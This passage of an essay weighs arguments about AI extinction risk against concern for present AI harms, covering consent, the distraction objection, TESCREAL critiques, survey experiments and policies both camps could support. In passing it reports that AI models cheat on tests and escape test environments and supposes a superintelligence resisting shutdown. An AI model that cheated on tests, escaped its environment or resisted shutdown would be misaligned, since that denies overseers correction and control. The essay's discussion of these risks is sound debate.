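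Häggström therefore wants informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He finds Bostrom's silence about consent "shockingly elitist". Bostrom replies that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the risks can help the patient choose. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but in making it Bostrom concedes that the calculation can't settle the matter.

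Supporters of speed can point out that delay also kills people who never agreed to it. A man with terminal cancer might want to take the risk, but die because a majority voted to wait. That harm is real, but exposing everyone else to a new danger is harder to justify than failing to provide a cure that may never exist. The people exposed would include children, who are too young to consent and have the most years to lose. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so a company that built superintelligence now could hardly claim to be doing what the public wants.

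## Whether fear of extinction draws attention from present harms

Many people object that the debate about extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, but do not dispute any of the four premises. People often combine this objection with two others, that the risk of extinction is not real and that talking about it serves AI companies or an ideology. A person can hold any one of these views without the others, and only the view that the risk is not real would make the argument unsound.

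Newport takes that view in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. If he is right, premise 1 is false, at least for those companies. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) makes the narrower claim that AI will not kill everyone by 2030. Someone could agree with him and still fear that it will by 2045. He also thinks that constant talk of doom has made AI's real harms worse, but that could be true whether or not the four premises are true.

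### Harms already done

Branko Marcetic makes a good case for attending to the present in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). In spring 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely reported that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American planes had taken off to help intercept it before officials noticed the mistake. Marcetic also connects AI with a strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Military staff had used Palantir's Maven system to cut the time spent choosing targets from hours to a few minutes, and had assumed that the system would catch any errors.

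Marcetic argues that AI is dangerous now because it makes mistakes and people trust it anyway, though he does not dismiss superintelligence. The two worries overlap in the case of the ship, since a war between the United States and China would also make an AI catastrophe more likely.

Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, worries more about who controls AI. He blames the very rich, who he thinks have already damaged the planet for profit and now have a new tool. Despite his title, he expects a superintelligence would probably care as little about people as people do about ants. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

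Whether present harms are more urgent depends partly on how soon AI could cause extinction. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responded to a statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It argued that signatories who thought existing systems might kill everyone should demand that companies shut down their data centres. Most signatories presumably thought the danger was further off, so nearer risks deserved more weight. That was a fair reply in 2023, but it does not answer Coxon or Hubinger, who think AI could kill everyone within a decade.

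A better reason to put present harms first is that people know how to reduce them. An army can require someone to check a chatbot's report before planes take off, and can see whether the rule works. Nobody can yet measure how much a piece of alignment research lowers the risk of extinction.

### Cremer and Kemp on the study of existential risk

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the values and methods of existential risk research. They think its most influential writers combine three unusual beliefs: that people should use technology to become more than human, that a future with more happy lives is always better, and that effects on the distant future matter most. Humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe, by Bostrom's definition, if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt most people would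 agree, and think it undemocratic for a small, wealthy group to define the danger for everyone.

They also distrust calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous values. Bostrom has allowed a 1 per cent chance of 10^54 future lives. With those figures, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would save 10^32 lives on average, and no present harm could outweigh that. If only the eight billion people now alive count, lowering the risk by one part in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives on average, somewhat more than malaria kills in a year. That is a strong reason to act, but it can be weighed against other good causes.

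Cremer and Kemp accept that extinction would be bad on many different theories of value. Their criticism therefore weakens the claim that extinction risk outranks everything else, but not the four premises. They have a point about evidence when they argue that researchers looking for a single hazard capable of killing everyone will favour speculative dangers, because nobody can rule them out.

Cremer and Kemp are also right that fear can lead to bad policy. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where the executive had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disasters. They would prefer public deliberation, and think the field gives up too easily on bans. Research on weather modification seems to have declined after a 1976 treaty banned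 its use as a weapon. They criticized Ord for recommending safety research instead of a moratorium, though he has since called for one.

### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping beliefs, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue, in an account summarized in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that these beliefs are rooted in twentieth-century eugenics and that many of the same prejudices survive among people building AGI. They also argue that these people use the language of safety to avoid responsibility for systems that hurt marginalized groups.

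Gebru and Torres's best argument, which does not depend on this history, is that AGI is unsafe by its nature. Engineers make a product safe by testing it for its intended uses, as Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. This supports premise 2, because a system that nobody can test properly may well not do what people want.

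Gebru and Torres's account of where these beliefs came from is less convincing. Many effective altruists work mainly on global poverty, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. Even if their account were right, the beliefs could still be true. A shared ideology would, however, be a reason to give less weight to expert opinion, because a hundred researchers who all learned to expect disaster from the same few writers are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements. But the evidence that models cheat and escape from test environments does not depend on anyone's ideology.

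Torres takes the danger seriously. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres argues that the chief executives' own estimates of the danger are grounds for shutting down their companies, and asks what would happen to a fertilizer company that announced its new compound might kill everyone in North America. Torres also expects a catastrophe if the companies succeed, because an elite would turn itself into digital beings and leave everyone else behind.

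### Whether warnings are marketing

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for companies that would rather not discuss the harm they do. She finds it suspicious that executives issued their warnings just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Garzón (2026), in *Have we lost control over AI?*, observes that AI companies' share prices have risen sharply through years of such warnings. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate by persuading people that its engineers are geniuses who must know best.

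The investor Marc Andreessen makes a similar accusation from the opposite political direction. Writing for his firm, a16z, he compares the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on principle and bootleggers profited from the ban. He thinks large companies will use sincere worriers as cover for rules that benefit themselves, and he gives the example of America's biggest banks, which grew after the financial reforms of 2010. Andreessen has his own interest, since his firm invests in AI. He also concedes that people's arguments have to be considered on their merits, whatever their motives.

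Cook gives several reasons to doubt that the warnings are pure hype. The companies tried to keep their trouble controlling AI quiet until whistleblowers and others exposed it, and they have lobbied hard against laws that such revelations make more likely. The news also seemed to frighten investors while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of $2 trillion. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell in September. Cook thinks the executives spoke up mainly to calm the public and prevent outside regulation, which is more plausible than a plot to raise share prices. But a warning can be accurate even if it serves the person giving it, just as burglary is a real risk even though alarm companies profit from fear of it.

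### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, about 1,500 were in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

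Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. Reading about existential risk raised their ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Its effects on their ratings of immediate harms were as follows.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
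|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the only result that suggests distraction, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. The average of the two samples, weighted by size, is a fall of about a tenth of a point. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

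This is good evidence that a few alarming articles do not make readers stop caring about bias, false information or lost jobs. But participants could rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. The participants also read five headlines on one occasion, which is very different from months of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and the attention of regulators as open questions.

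### Money, law and the press

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues looked for evidence that fear of extinction draws attention from present harms, and found little. The team is not neutral, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of extinction, so the fear may not have caused the investment. They also cite evidence that organizations working on AI ethics kept their funding. Distraction is still possible, because those organizations might have received more if donors had not given hundreds of millions of dollars to the study of existential risk, though nobody knows what those donors would otherwise have supported.

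Laws and executive orders provide better evidence. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the most powerful models. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed rules on both kinds of danger. In these cases, hostility to regulation weakened protections against present harms more than fear of extinction did.

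The distraction claim fits international meetings better, since Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasized existential risk. But the House of Lords said such fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The paper adds that even a debate about immediate harms can overlook poorer countries such as Kenya, where misinformation was a problem before chatbots existed.

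Extinction dominated the news in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic among millions of people who had not known that researchers calculate the odds of extinction. Yet news outlets kept reporting other harms. Marcetic's article of 24 September draws on reports from the previous ten days by CNN about the Chinese ship, and by the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* about students who rely on AI. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026) reports that New York City and Los Angeles announced bans on students' use of generative AI that month. Coverage of one danger may even have drawn attention to the other by making people more suspicious of AI companies in general.

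### Pinker on fatalism

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker makes a different complaint about talk of doom. He fears that people who keep hearing that humanity is finished will see no point in making sacrifices to save it. He cites a 2013 survey by Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley of about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Most of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the world's future looks grim, "so we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

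However, almost 80 per cent of all respondents in the same survey agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future, while about half agreed with the gloomier statement. At least about a quarter must therefore have agreed with both, so wanting to look after one's family is poor evidence of having given up on the world. The survey also can't show that warnings caused the gloom.

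Events in 2026 also count against Pinker. After weeks of predictions that AI might kill everyone, most Americans wanted slower development and government control, so they had not become resigned. He could still be right about some people, or about what happens if the warnings continue for decades and nothing changes.

Pinker has a stronger point about false alarms. In the same book, he blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on American fears of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. Governments that believe exaggerated accounts of what superintelligence could do might similarly decide that they must build it first. That would be worse than distraction, because it would increase the risk people were warning about.

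### What both camps could support

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) is an attempt to reconcile concern about extinction with concern about present harms. It describes how existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity. Several policies would address both concerns.

One is to investigate accidents. Cook points out that no government agency has the job of investigating escapes by AI agents, as one does for plane crashes. The European Commission may partly fill this gap, since it reportedly plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over such escapes (Reuters, December 2026). A permanent investigator with access to company records could examine both the attack on Hugging Face and the false report about the Chinese ship.

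Outside testing would also help, since an evaluator with full access could look for both racial bias and attempts to deceive. But Gebru and Torres's objection still applies, because no set of tests can cover every use of a general system. Like many people who fear superintelligence, they would rather have companies build systems with a defined purpose.

Liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, works best for ordinary harms. A company worth $2 trillion could compensate the victims of a faulty medical system, but if it harmed everyone on Earth, its entire value would equal $250 per person, and after an extinction no one would be left to sue. To deter the worst disasters, a government would have to penalize companies for taking risks, before any harm occurred.

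The two camps disagree over which systems to regulate. Newsom objected that the bill he vetoed focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialized ones that might do as much damage. Limits on training, such as those Scher and colleagues propose, would not affect a small program that chooses bombing targets. Conversely, removing bias from training data would make a hiring system fairer, but it would probably not stop a superintelligence from resisting shutdown.

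They also disagree about how much power to give governments. A research ban with inspectors might seem reasonable to someone who expects extinction, but Cremer and Kemp would see a risk of the emergency powers they warn about. Even Torres and the supporters of a ban on superintelligence, who both want development to stop now, disagree about what should happen later. The ban proposed in 2025 would allow a safe superintelligence that the public wanted, whereas Torres thinks that even one that did what its makers wanted would lead to humanity's replacement.
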